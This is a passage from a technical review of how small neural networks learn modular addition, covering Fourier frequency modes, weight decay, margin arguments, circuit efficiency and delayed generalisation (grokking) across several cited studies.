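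An earlier run with the same settings, random seed and training pairs kept the same four frequencies and a fifth, frequency 6. In the later run, frequency 6 rose slightly and then faded. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding errors that vary between sessions on the graphics processor. So in this set-up, the starting weights and training pairs don't fully determine the number of modes. The other four frequencies survived both times, which suggests that rounding mattered mainly for a mode close to the threshold.

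### When one mode needs another

Ding and colleagues never obtained a network with only one circle, although competition alone would favour a single surviving mode. To test how the circles work together, they removed all but one, two or three and tracked the held-out loss during training. With one circle the network could not do the task, with two the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

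However, two circles can be enough. Ding and colleagues first trained a network normally and noted which two circles were strongest at the end. They then went back to the starting embedding, removed all frequencies except those two, and trained again. The network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with just those two circles, and the loss fell sooner than in the original run. When they kept two random frequencies, the network struggled and ended up with at least three circles. When they kept only the strongest frequency, others grew from zero until there were four.

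The margins help explain why two modes are possible but less convenient. For p = 59, two modes of strength 1 can have a margin of at most about 0.39, whichever frequencies they use. That is 0.19 per mode, compared with 0.35 per mode for frequencies 3, 15 and 17, so two modes need larger weights to do as well. The margins don't explain why the best two frequencies did so much better than two random ones. Their larger initial signals may have helped, or they may have suited the starting weights in the later layers.

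Ding and colleagues also looked for cooperation in the way the signals change during training. Ecologists describe interacting species with the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which the growth of one population depends on products of population sizes. When they fitted such equations to the circles, there were too many free coefficients and the predicted signals soon became unstable. A simpler linear system worked better:

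dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ,

where xᵢ is the signal of frequency i. A positive aᵢⱼ means that frequency i grows faster when frequency j is strong, and a negative one means that it grows more slowly. The system closely matched the signals over the first 1,000 steps. It still matched them reasonably well after a method called Lasso had set most of the coefficients to zero. Some of the remaining coefficients were positive and others negative, which Ding and colleagues interpret as pairs of circles that help each other and pairs that compete.

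This fit is weak evidence about how particular pairs of circles affect each other. With 29 frequencies, the full system has 870 coefficients, enough to fit many sets of smooth curves even if the circles don't interact. Even with few coefficients, two signals can rise together because both respond to the same change elsewhere in the network. A better test would enlarge one circle and measure whether another then survives more often. Ding and colleagues changed one circle at a time in their perturbation test, but reported only whether that circle survived.

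The linear system also differs from the growth equation, in which a small mode's growth depends on the square of its size. Ding and colleagues suggest that very wide networks may behave almost linearly during training. A linear system can also approximate nonlinear growth over a short period, so the good fit doesn't rule out a threshold.

### Two theories of the order of learning

If modes are learned at different times, the order could determine which ones are left out. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin and colleagues) explains the order for networks with one hidden layer, very small starting weights and squared error. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones, which affect the output. Each dormant neuron turns towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error. The first to grow large enough becomes active, and the active neurons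 then adjust together until the loss stops falling. The neurons that are still dormant then respond to the error that is left.

For modular addition with inputs built from waves of unequal strength, Kunin and colleagues prove that the best match for a dormant neuron is always the strongest wave the network hasn't learned yet. The estimated waiting time grows with the inverse cube of the wave's strength, so for dormant neurons of the same size, a wave half as strong takes eight times as long. The predicted order matches the order of learning in their modulo-20 network. The estimate assumes that neurons line up with a wave instantly and that all the neurons for one frequency become active together.

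Under squared error, each frequency has its own target. Once at least six neurons have learned a frequency as well as possible, that frequency no longer adds to the error, and the error at other frequencies stays the same. Groups of neurons with different frequencies therefore don't compete, unlike modes under cross-entropy. The theory predicts that a network with at least 3p neurons, enough for six per frequency, eventually learns every frequency in the input pattern, though stopping training early would leave out the weakest ones.

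With one-hot inputs, all the waves are equally strong, so the starting weights must determine the order. A trainable embedding makes the waves unequal again, because its circles have different sizes. The theory does not cover this case, but its prediction that strong waves have an advantage agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that frequencies with large initial signals usually survive.

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, divides the learning of a two-layer network into three stages. In the first, the output layer fits the training examples using the random responses of the hidden neurons, so the network appears to memorise, but the gradient that reaches the hidden neurons carries information about the correct answers. In the second stage, each hidden neuron uses this information to learn independently of the others. Its weights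 change to increase a function Tian calls the energy, and the local maxima of this function are the features the network can learn.

Because the neurons climb separately, several can reach the same peak while no neuron reaches some other peak. In the third stage the neurons start to interact, and Tian proves that the gradient then shifts towards features the network has not yet learned. This interaction should therefore increase the number of different modes. Tian also derives scaling laws for how feature emergence depends on the amount of training data, so a small training set may limit what the network can learn.

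Under both theories, a network should keep adding modes while useful ones are missing. That fits the networks with one-hot inputs that learned every frequency, but not Ding and colleagues' networks, which started with 29 circles and lost most of them. Kunin and colleagues' theory has no weight decay, so a frequency that falls behind is learned later rather than removed.

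## How weight decay limits the number of modes

Vaintrob suggested that regularisation, such as weight decay, stops a network from learning every mode even when the network has room for all of them. The argument is that weight decay limits the total norm of the weights, and every mode uses up some of that norm. A mode with half as much squared norm would be less than half as strong, so a network would get a larger margin from a few strong modes than from many weak ones. The first two claims hold fairly well, but how much a mode weakens when its squared norm is halved depends on the network's design and on how the norm is defined.

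### Does weight decay limit the norm?

Weight decay adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm of the weights. The weights stop growing when further growth would increase this penalty by more than it reduces the loss, so weight decay doesn't set a fixed limit on the norm.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, measured the weight norm of small modular addition networks when held-out accuracy first reached 90%. The norm was about 63 with weight decay λ = 0.3, 55 with λ = 1 and 49 with λ = 3. At λ = 3, changing the learning rate tenfold left it between 48.7 and 49.1. Weight decay therefore limits the norm, but not very sharply, since ten times as much decay lowered it by only 22%. The norm also grew with the modulus p, from 42 for p = 29 to 67 for p = 97.

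The same researchers then held the norm fixed by rescaling all the weights after every step. With p = 59, networks learned to generalise at every norm tried between 46 and 71, so a generalising solution doesn't need one particular norm. They took about 1,500 steps at the lowest norm and 28,000 at the highest. The experiment didn't measure how many modes the networks learned.

### What a mode costs and what it gives

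Weight decay penalizes each mode separately, so strengthening one mode doesn't reduce the penalty on another. This is because the Fourier transform preserves sums of squares up to a constant factor. The squared norm of the embedding is therefore proportional to the sum of the squared sizes of its frequency components, and the same is true of the output weights.

The benefit depends on how many sets of weights the signal passes through. In a network with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases, halving all the weights of a mode halves the neurons' outputs, and the halved output weights halve the result again. The mode's strength is therefore proportional to the square of its norm. A trainable embedding or a second hidden layer adds another factor, which makes the strength proportional to the cube of the norm. Squaring neurons with one-hot inputs also give a cube,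 as in the three-factor model.

If this power is D, a mode with half the squared norm keeps (1/2)^(D/2) of its strength, which is 50% for D = 2, 35% for D = 3 and 25% for D = 4. The third step of the argument therefore holds for D = 3 and above but fails for D = 2.

Each increase in the margin lowers the cross-entropy loss by less than the one before. With p = 13 and equal scores for all wrong answers, a margin of 5 lowers the loss from 2.56 to 0.08, and a margin of 2.5 lowers it to 0.69, which is 76% of the improvement. These diminishing returns don't favour many weak modes over a few strong ones, because the network adds up the scores of all its modes before the loss is computed. Which arrangement gives the lower loss depends on how much total margin each way of dividing the norm produces.

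### An illustration with p = 13

The calculation below is an illustration and doesn't describe a trained network. Suppose that a mode's strength is the cube of its norm, and that m modes share a total squared norm of 1 equally. Each mode then has a norm of 1/√m and a strength of 1/(m√m). Let the average gap be the margin per mode when every mode has strength 1. The total margin is m times the strength times the average gap, or

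average gap / √m.

The table gives this margin for the best choice of frequencies and its average over all possible choices.

| Modes | Best frequencies | Average gap | Margin, best choice | Margin, average choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | any | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 1, 5 | 0.656 | 0.464 | 0.311 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.783 | 0.452 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.849 | 0.425 | 0.388 |
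| 5 | any five | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 6 | all | 1.083 | 0.442 | 0.442 |

Two modes can give a margin of 0.464, which is only 5% larger than the margin with all six, and only three of the fifteen possible pairs of frequencies reach it. If the starting weights determine the frequencies at random, using all six modes is better on average.

The result also depends on which norm is limited. If the budget is the sum of the cubes of the modes' norms, dividing it among modes doesn't change their total strength. The margin then equals the average gap, and using all six modes clearly gives the largest margin. Morwani and colleagues limit a norm of this kind in their maximum-margin theorem, in which the best network uses every frequency. With D = 2, the ordinary norm gives the same result as the sum of cubes does here.

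A larger budget multiplies every margin in the table by the same factor, so it doesn't change which number of modes has the largest margin. So the argument can explain why a network learns few modes, but it doesn't imply that more weight decay leads to fewer modes.

Very small budgets are an exception, because the loss then depends on all the wrong answers rather than mainly on the highest-scoring one. With a budget that would give a single mode a strength of 1, the loss is 1.80 for one mode, 1.92 for the best two and 2.16 for all six. With a budget that would give it a strength of 5, the losses are 0.87, 0.44 and 0.84. Strong decay might therefore favour a single mode, but only when the network is doing badly anyway.

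### Larger moduli and more layers

The argument is stronger for larger moduli. Nanda and colleagues' transformer for p = 113 used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At equal strengths, these have an average gap of 0.48, so under the assumptions of the illustration they give a margin of 0.216. All 56 frequencies together give 0.135, and a single frequency gives 0.0015. The average gap can't exceed 1.009 for this modulus, so any set of more than 22 equal modes gives a smaller margin than these five. This rules out most possible numbers of modes, but still leaves others besides five.

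The power D may also explain why McCracken and colleagues' networks learned far fewer frequencies once they had a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer. With ReLU neurons, either change raises D from 2 to 3. At D = 2, dividing the norm among more modes doesn't lower their total strength, so using every frequency gives the largest margin. At D = 3, each added mode lowers the total strength. Further layers raise D again, and McCracken and colleagues found that adding them reduced the number of frequencies a little more. In the p = 13 illustration with D = 4, the best two modes give a margin of 0.328 and all six give 0.181.

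The ReLU networks of He and colleagues and of Morwani and colleagues also fit this pattern. They too had one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, and they used every frequency.

This explanation is still a conjecture. It compares how well different solutions use a given norm, but training may not reach the best one. It also doesn't explain why widening the hidden layer lowered the number of modes in McCracken and colleagues' experiments.

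*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found another difference between architectures trained on modular addition. A transformer had 98.5% of its embedding's energy (the sum of squared Fourier coefficients) in five frequencies, while two plain networks, one with ReLU neurons and one with a smoother variant called GELU, had about 75% in their top five. The transformer multiplies more layers together, which would favour fewer modes, but other differences between the designs could also explain the gap.

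### What happens when decay varies

The most direct test would be to change only the weight decay and count the modes. No published experiment seems to have done this. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies over many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, but used the counts to compare networks of different depths.

The closest measurement to a count of modes is an effective number of neurons. Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 with two strengths of weight decay at each of three learning rates. They calculated the effective number from how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over the first hidden layer's 256 neurons. Tripling the decay from 0.001 to 0.003 lowered it from 160 to 146 at the lowest learning rate, from 157 to 136 at the middle one and from 152 to 142 at the highest. More decay therefore concentrated the computation in somewhat fewer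 neurons, but it may not have changed the number of modes, since a mode can lose some of its neurons and still exist.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, where a tenth of the training answers were random, increasing weight decay stopped the network from memorising before it stopped it from generalising. At λ = 0.0005 the network no longer fitted the random answers but still generalised. It learned nothing useful only when λ reached 0.001.

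The order makes sense if decay removes the weights that contribute least relative to their norm. Weights that store a random answer help with only one training example, while a mode helps with every input pair. Wang and colleagues separated the change in each neuron's squared norm into growth from the training loss and shrinkage from decay. In the neurons that grew, the growth from the training loss came mostly from the examples with correct answers. But contribution relative to norm doesn't explain why only some modes survive, because all frequencies are equally useful in modular addition.

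### Growth from leftover error

Weight decay can also help modes grow. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher et al.) shows how this works for squared error. Decay keeps the weights slightly too small for the network's outputs to reach their targets, so some error remains even after the network classifies all the training examples correctly. This remaining error keeps changing the network's features.

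The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much the outputs change when training adjusts the weights. For each pattern of outputs, such as a wave of one frequency, the kernel has a strength Λ. A large Λ means that small changes to the weights can easily produce that pattern. If Λ stays fixed during the first phase of training in a network with D = 2, the fraction of the pattern that remains unlearned is

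2λ/(Λ + 2λ),

where λ is the weight decay relative to the scale of the loss. With λ = 1, a pattern with Λ = 98 has 2% of its target left, and one with Λ = 2 has 50% left. The patterns that the current features represent worst therefore keep the most error.

The leftover error then increases Λ, while decay reduces it. Pracher and colleagues simplify this to one equation for each mode:

dΛ/dt = 2λ·(ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ).

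Here y is the size of the target and a measures how strongly the error changes Λ. Both the growth and the decay are multiplied by λ, because weight decay also causes the remaining error that drives the growth. When λ is small, the number of training steps before the network generalises should therefore be proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate.

More weight decay speeds up this process but also makes the mode settle at a lower level. If ay = 1, Λ settles at 0.86 for λ = 0.15 and at 0.41 for λ = 1. The network's output contains 74% of the target wave in the first case and 17% in the second. Above a certain decay, the mode can't grow strong enough for the network to answer held-out pairs correctly. With still more decay, the network can't fit the training examples either.

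Pracher and colleagues tested these predictions by training 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, using 84 learning rates (η) and 90 strengths of weight decay (λ). Each network had 256 ReLU neurons and trained for 24,000 steps from the same starting weights. At weak decay, the boundary between networks that only memorised and networks that generalised roughly followed η ∝ 1/λ. The time until held-out accuracy first reached 10% also scaled as predicted. In the fitted theory, modes become too weak for generalisation when λ exceeds 0.0007, and the network can't keep fitting its training data when λ exceeds about 0.00084. In one run at λ = 0.00125, training accuracy rose to 95% and then fell to 20%. A set of 1,890 transformers had a similar boundary at weak decay.

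The experiment supports the general shape of the theory better than its details. Pracher and colleagues fitted the positions of the boundaries to the results and had to slow the predicted growth by a factor of 25. They also point out that models with fixed features can show the same 1/(ηλ) delay, so the timing alone doesn't prove that modes are growing.

An intervention gives more direct evidence that better features early in training shorten the delay before networks generalize. Researchers trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, with the same starting weights and training data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, they pushed one network's kernel towards that of an already trained network. The networks given this push reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. However, the intervention changed several frequencies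 at once.

In this theory, modes grow smoothly even when accuracy jumps. The network gets a held-out pair right once the modes pass that pair's threshold strength, so accuracy is the share of pairs whose thresholds the modes have passed. Suppose a mode's strength rises steadily from 0 to 1 and nearly all the thresholds lie between 0.50 and 0.55. Accuracy then rises from almost nothing to almost 100% in a twentieth of the time the mode takes to grow.

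The theory doesn't explain why a network would keep only a few modes. It treats each mode separately, and any mode with a positive target grows, even from Λ = 0, because the theory holds *a* constant. Pracher and colleagues note that *a* is proportional to the square of the weights' size, so the push on a very small mode should shrink too. Holding *a* constant removes this disadvantage, which makes small modes die out in the three-factor equation.

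### Networks that generalise without weight decay

Some networks learn modular addition without any explicit weight decay. In the dialogue with Hänni, Vaintrob called the need for it a "persistent myth". In Vaintrob's experiments with Rimsky, efficiently designed networks often generalised straight away without regularisation, and some networks with frozen layers did better without it. Vaintrob also cited Andrey Gromov's work as showing that networks can generalise long after memorising, without regularisation. Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for weights that solve the task using every frequency, and the solution becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. So a solution that uses every mode is available to a network without decay.

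Vaintrob replies that training can favour small weights even without a penalty, an effect called implicit regularisation. If the weights start small, a solution with a small norm is closer, so training reaches it in fewer steps. Little error then remains, so the weights change little after that. With cross-entropy, gradient descent also tends to favour solutions with a large margin relative to their norm. The comparison between few and many modes could therefore still apply when λ is zero.

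But implicit regularisation isn't always enough for generalisation. Wang and colleagues tried three scales of starting weights, the smallest giving weights a typical size of about 0.0005, and found no generalisation when weight decay was absent or too weak. Truong and colleagues review reports of networks that generalised without weight decay while their norm grew. A growing norm is compatible with training favouring large margins relative to the norm, but it rules out the idea that generalisation always comes from shrinking weights.

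The reply also risks making the argument impossible to test. Vaintrob counts anything that encourages lower-norm solutions as regularisation, so if a network learns few modes without weight decay, one can always say that something else regularised it. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure how much norm each mode uses and check whether networks under less pressure to keep their norm low learn more modes.

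### How the optimiser changes the outcome

Vaintrob and Rimsky found that Adam generalised much better than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and that a fairly high learning rate worked better than a low one. The effect of the learning rate may partly come from weight decay, because each step shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ, so a higher learning rate also means more decay per step. But lower learning rates did worse even when Vaintrob and Rimsky trained for correspondingly longer, which roughly evens out the total decay.

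Vaintrob favours the explanation that large steps make it harder for a network to stay in a memorising solution. In Hänni's summary, such solutions lie in narrow dips of the loss, where a step that helps with one example can spoil the answer to another. A generalising circuit helps with all the examples, so their gradients agree more. This could explain why larger steps favour generalisation, but it doesn't predict how many modes the network will use.

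The effect of λ also depends on the optimiser. Wang and colleagues needed about 1,000 times as much decay with AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly, as with Adam and a squared penalty. If η and λ are both 0.001, AdamW's decay shrinks a weight by one millionth of its value per step, or about 2% over 20,000 steps. Adam instead rescales the penalty's gradient along with the gradient of the loss. If the gradient of the loss is close to zero for some weight, Adam enlarges the tiny decay term to a full step of about 0.001, so a weight of 0.1 can disappear in about 100 steps. A weak mode could therefore die out much faster under Adam with a penalty than under AdamW with the same λ.

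Sager and colleagues found the clearest evidence that the total norm doesn't determine how a network uses its modes. They compared ordinary Adam training with a version that gave every neuron in the first hidden layer a gradient of the same size. The networks ended up with almost the same norm (26.1 and 26.7) and average margin (5.0 and 5.2), but the equal-gradient networks relied on more frequencies. When Sager and colleagues kept only the eight strongest of the 15 input frequencies, the ordinary networks still answered 97% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 86% for the equal-gradient networks.

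Further tests showed that the change in how the network used its neurons came from the balance between gradient and decay. When the researchers reduced the decay on neurons with small gradients and left the gradients alone, the computation spread over the neurons just as evenly. When they scaled each neuron's gradient and decay together, the computation stayed concentrated. They didn't count frequencies in these tests.

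They also trained networks with deep feedback control, a method that replaces the usual gradient with a signal that steers the output towards its target. These networks had a norm of 13.1, half that of the ordinary ones, and a much smaller margin. But they needed 9.3 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, compared with 6.7 for the ordinary networks, so a smaller norm doesn't always mean fewer modes.

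## When modes form during delayed generalisation

Held-out accuracy can jump even if the modes that produce it grow smoothly, as in Pracher and colleagues' theory of leftover error. Researchers have tested whether modes grow smoothly by measuring them during the long period when a network answers every training pair correctly but still fails on held-out pairs.

### Growth before the jump

Nanda and colleagues trained their modulo-113 transformer for 40,000 steps, using the same 30% of the pairs at every step and a weight decay of 1. They tracked excluded loss, which is the training loss with the five key frequencies removed, and restricted loss, which is the loss with only those frequencies kept. The run had three phases.

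| Phase | Steps | Held-out loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

At first the network fitted the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 steps the ordinary loss curves barely moved, but the fit depended increasingly on those frequencies, and the strengths of the five cosines in the scores grew smoothly. The modes therefore formed well before held-out accuracy rose, which happened suddenly and only when training removed what was left of the memorising solution.

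Because both altered losses rely on frequencies chosen from the finished network, Nanda and colleagues also computed excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and took the largest value at every step. This version can be computed without knowing the final solution, and its curves looked broadly similar.

Four more runs with other random seeds went through the same phases. All of them finished memorising at around step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Three of these networks ended up with four key frequencies and one with three, so the number of modes varied between three and five within the same set-up.

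The sum of the squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The embedding became concentrated in a few frequencies, also mostly during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, and their networks did not generalise without some form of regularisation. Networks regularised with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also generalised, but their embeddings were not concentrated in a few frequencies. Dropout may lead to more modes, or it may only leave remnants of unused ones in place.

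The gradual growth counts against the idea that a network wanders at random until it finds the general solution. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier account of the same research, made this argument. It is less clear when the growth begins. In a comment on that post, Nanda pointed to Eric Michaud's animation of an embedding during training, plotted on the two axes along which the final embedding varies most. The points form a rough circle at the start of training and a circle by the end. An unrelated plane would show a shapeless cloud, so the final circle probably grew from one in the starting weights. But Nanda conceded that such a head start is hard to tell apart from the network finding the circle by luck within the first 200 steps.

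### Why weight decay would replace one solution with another

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) ask why a network that already fits its training examples would change its solution. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm. Weight decay favours the generalising circuit if it is more efficient than the memorising one, because the network can then reach the same training loss with smaller weights.

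Their toy model treats the two circuits as fixed tables of answers and trains only their strengths, g for the generalising circuit and m for the memorising one. On a training pair, both circuits favour the correct answer, which scores g + m. On a held-out pair, the correct answer scores g and a wrong answer scores m. Suppose there are 113 possible answers, and g rises from 2 to 8 while m falls from 8 to 2. The training loss stays at 0.005, but the held-out margin, g − m, goes from −6 to 6. Held-out accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% when g overtakes m, even if both strengths change gradually.

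Generalisation is delayed only if the generalising circuit is both more efficient and slower to learn than the memorising circuit. Varma and colleagues checked both conditions by simulating the toy model. Held-out loss never fell when they made the generalising circuit less efficient, and it fell without delay when both circuits were equally quick to learn.

Efficiency depends on the amount of training data. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer to any new training pair, so its norm need not change. A memorising circuit needs more norm to store each new pair. Memorising should therefore be more efficient with very few pairs, and generalising with many. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. They argue that it should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits without changing which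 is more efficient.

### Testing the critical dataset size

To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained some transformers on addition modulo 113 with random answers, so these networks could only memorise. They trained others on enough correct pairs that the waves of the general solution produced more than 95% of the size of the networks' scores. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, but the generalising networks did not.

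Efficiency also varied a lot between random seeds. Varma and colleagues suggest that different sets of key frequencies may differ in efficiency. Consistent with this, the best pair of frequencies in the illustration with p = 13 had a margin about 50% larger than the average pair for the same norm. The critical dataset size may therefore depend on which modes a network learns.

The theory also implies that a network can lose a general solution. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised, then continued training on a subset. If the subset was large enough, the networks still answered the other pairs correctly. Below a fairly sharp limit on the subset's size, accuracy on those pairs fell almost to zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The limit was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts.

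They also looked for partial generalisation, which might occur near the critical size if the two circuits are about equally efficient. They ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the total. At least six of the 200 runs ended with clear partial generalisation, and a run they show in detail settled at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of steps, or passed through several plateaus, before generalising fully.

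Six runs out of 200 are weak evidence for a stable mixture of circuits, and Varma and colleagues say their theory does not strictly require one. In the toy model, a circuit's strength is proportional to its norm to the power κ, which plays the same role as D in the earlier calculation of how modes share a norm. If κ is 2 or more, splitting strength between two circuits never lowers the total penalty, so the solution with the lowest penalty uses only the more efficient circuit. Transformers multiply many layers of weights, so the partial results may be slow transitions that had not finished. Varma and colleagues guess that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

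They also guess that each plateau ends when a more efficient generalising circuit, which took longer to learn, replaces an earlier one. In modular addition, the new circuit could be a different set of frequencies. If so, a network might replace some of its modes long after it has fitted the training pairs. Counting the frequencies before and after each plateau would test this.

### Results for and against the theory

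Other experiments also fit the efficiency theory. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on data with some random answers, moderate weight decay removed the memorised answers but kept the general rule. Truong and colleagues' networks generalised even with their norm held constant, which is possible if strength moves from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

A failure to generalise within a fixed number of steps is poor evidence that a dataset is below the critical size. Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs and after a delay with 30% to 50%, but had not generalised after 40,000 steps with 10% or 20%. However, 20% of the pairs is about 2,550, which is more than the sizes at which Varma and colleagues' networks eventually generalised, so at 20% the transformers may have needed more time.

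One result is harder to reconcile with the theory. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the pairs with p = 53, the networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but did with a weight decay of 5. Nanda and colleagues suspected that memorising so few pairs takes little norm, so only strong decay would favour the general solution. According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of decay should not affect which solution a network ends up with. But it does affect how long the change takes, so the runs with weaker decay may have stopped too early. The ungrokking experiment avoids part of this problem because its networks start with the general solution.

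The theory's biggest limitation, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it does not explain late generalisation without any weight decay. They suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. This would explain why generalisation takes longer as decay gets weaker but still happens in some networks without it.

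### Modes inside the memorising solution

In the dialogue with Vaintrob, Hänni gave much the same account of efficiency, but was unsure how to think about several circuits in the same network that contribute to the scores independently. In a run by He and colleagues, the memorising and generalising solutions were not separate.

A network was trained on 75% of the pairs for addition modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2.0. By about step 1,000 it had learned the training pairs whose reverse was also in the training set, such as (3, 8) and (8, 3), but its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. By step 2,200 it had memorised those too.

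At that point it also answered about 70% of the held-out pairs correctly, but this was not real generalisation. The network applies the same weights to both inputs, so it has to give (3, 8) and (8, 3) the same answer. With 75% of the pairs in training, about 72% of the held-out pairs should have their reverse in the training set. The network failed completely on the held-out pairs that did not.

Even so, the modes were already visible in the weights. During memorisation, the frequencies within each neuron grew at different speeds, much as they do when a network trains on all the pairs. By step 2,200, one frequency had begun to dominate in most neurons, with smaller amounts of others. He and colleagues call this a perturbed Fourier solution. It fits the training pairs, but the extra frequencies cause errors on unseen pairs.

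Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron while the main one kept growing, and held-out loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, little training loss remained, so weight decay dominated and accuracy rose slowly towards 100%. The total size of the weights in this network grew until about step 10,000 and then began to shrink. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, it was already shrinking when the modes formed. A decrease in the total size of the weights is therefore not a reliable sign that modes are forming.

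The pruning happened within neurons, so it may not have reduced the number of modes in the network. The run also weakens the case for two competing circuits, since both solutions used the same neurons and even the same frequencies. The efficiency argument could still hold if a neuron with a single frequency produces larger useful scores relative to its norm than a neuron with several.

### Learning while the loss stays flat

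*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) showed that a network can generalise while its training loss stays nearly constant at a much higher level than in the experiments above. The loss in those experiments was close to zero by the time the networks generalised, so small further improvements in the fit could have been driving the change.

They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on 80% of the pairs for addition modulo 31. Before these runs, they had fixed a window from step 4,500 to step 12,000. Throughout this window, each network classified every training pair correctly, and its training loss stayed around 1.5, varying by less than 8%. At that loss, a network typically assigns a probability of only about 0.22 to the correct answer. Over the same window, held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

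One of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's two measurements of the hidden neurons is the share of the variation in their outputs that depends only on the sum a + b. This share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 during the window. Even the network with the largest possible margin reaches only 0.4, because its neurons also produce waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. The share can also rise because other variation shrinks, so a rise alone doesn't prove that the modes grew.

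The other measurement tests whether the hidden neurons' outputs already contain enough information for general answers. At regular intervals, the researchers fitted a new set of output weights to the training pairs and tested it on the held-out pairs, leaving the network unchanged. These refitted weights reached 90% accuracy by step 6,500 in every run, while the networks themselves reached it between steps 9,631 and 11,665. The hidden neurons' outputs therefore contained the necessary information more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output weights reached the same accuracy.

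The flat loss depends on an unusual optimiser. Each step has a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving when the loss hardly changes. The optimiser also moves the hidden weights equally far along every independent direction in their gradient. When the researchers replaced this hidden-weight update in deeper networks with an ordinary gradient scaled to a fixed length, the networks still generalised, but the loss kept falling. The researchers had also chosen the settings and the window using held-out accuracy on earlier runs. No run with one hidden layer and p = 47 or more met their main criterion of a nearly flat loss combined with late generalisation.

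The 20 networks started from random weights, with an enlarged first layer. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that a network can generalise on a loss plateau, but only from starting weights constructed for the purpose. One of their two theorems requires at least 515,302 neurons for p = 101. They didn't prove that training from random weights ever reaches such weights.

Their experiments with transformers give more evidence about the number of modes. They trained ten one-layer transformers on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. When accuracy reached 50%, the input to the output layer contained only 7 to 13 of the 56 frequencies. This time, refitted output weights did worse than the network, because the refit treated all 56 frequencies alike. When the researchers restricted the refit to the eight frequencies strongest on the training pairs, it reached 50% accuracy about 700 steps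 before the network did. Restricting the network's own scores to those eight frequencies gave a similar lead, so the restriction worked by removing memorised terms.

The modes were already good enough to generalise, but other terms in the scores hid them, which agrees with Nanda and colleagues' results. In the networks with one hidden layer, however, every frequency helped with held-out pairs. This difference matches the earlier one between networks with one-hot inputs and those with a trainable embedding.

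### Two meanings of grokking

Power and colleagues used "grokking" only for a late rise in held-out accuracy, but other researchers use it for any sudden rise. Vaintrob prefers the wider meaning because learning a generalising circuit works the same way before and after memorisation. Hänni kept the original meaning. Whether several disputed claims are true depends on which meaning is used.

| Claim | Grokking as a sudden rise | Grokking as a rise long after fitting |
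| --- | --- | --- |
| It happens only after memorisation | False: in most of Vaintrob and Rimsky's networks it came earlier | True by definition |
| It disappears with enough data | False: a sudden change remains with 95% of the pairs | True for the modulo-113 transformers with 60% or more |
| It requires weight decay | False: efficient networks often generalised at once without it | False in general, but some networks need regularisation |

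In Nanda and Lieberum's run with 95% of the pairs, training loss and held-out loss dropped suddenly and together, so generalisation was not delayed. Nanda later described delayed generalisation as fragile, appearing only with the right settings, since slightly more or less data makes a network generalise or memorise straight away.

When Vaintrob called it a "persistent myth" that grokking needs weight decay, he was partly criticising a recent DeepMind paper, apparently the one by Varma and colleagues. But Varma and colleagues discuss late generalisation without weight decay, so there was less disagreement than it seemed. Nanda and colleagues say their networks don't grok without regularisation, but this is also compatible with Vaintrob's results because it concerns late generalisation in one set-up.

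The two meanings also correspond to two causes of sudden improvement. When generalisation is delayed, modes can grow steadily for thousands of steps, and accuracy jumps when they overtake the memorised terms. When the network trains on 95% of the pairs, no long memorising phase hides the modes, so the sudden drop in loss suggests that the modes themselves grow quickly, as the three-factor growth equation predicts.

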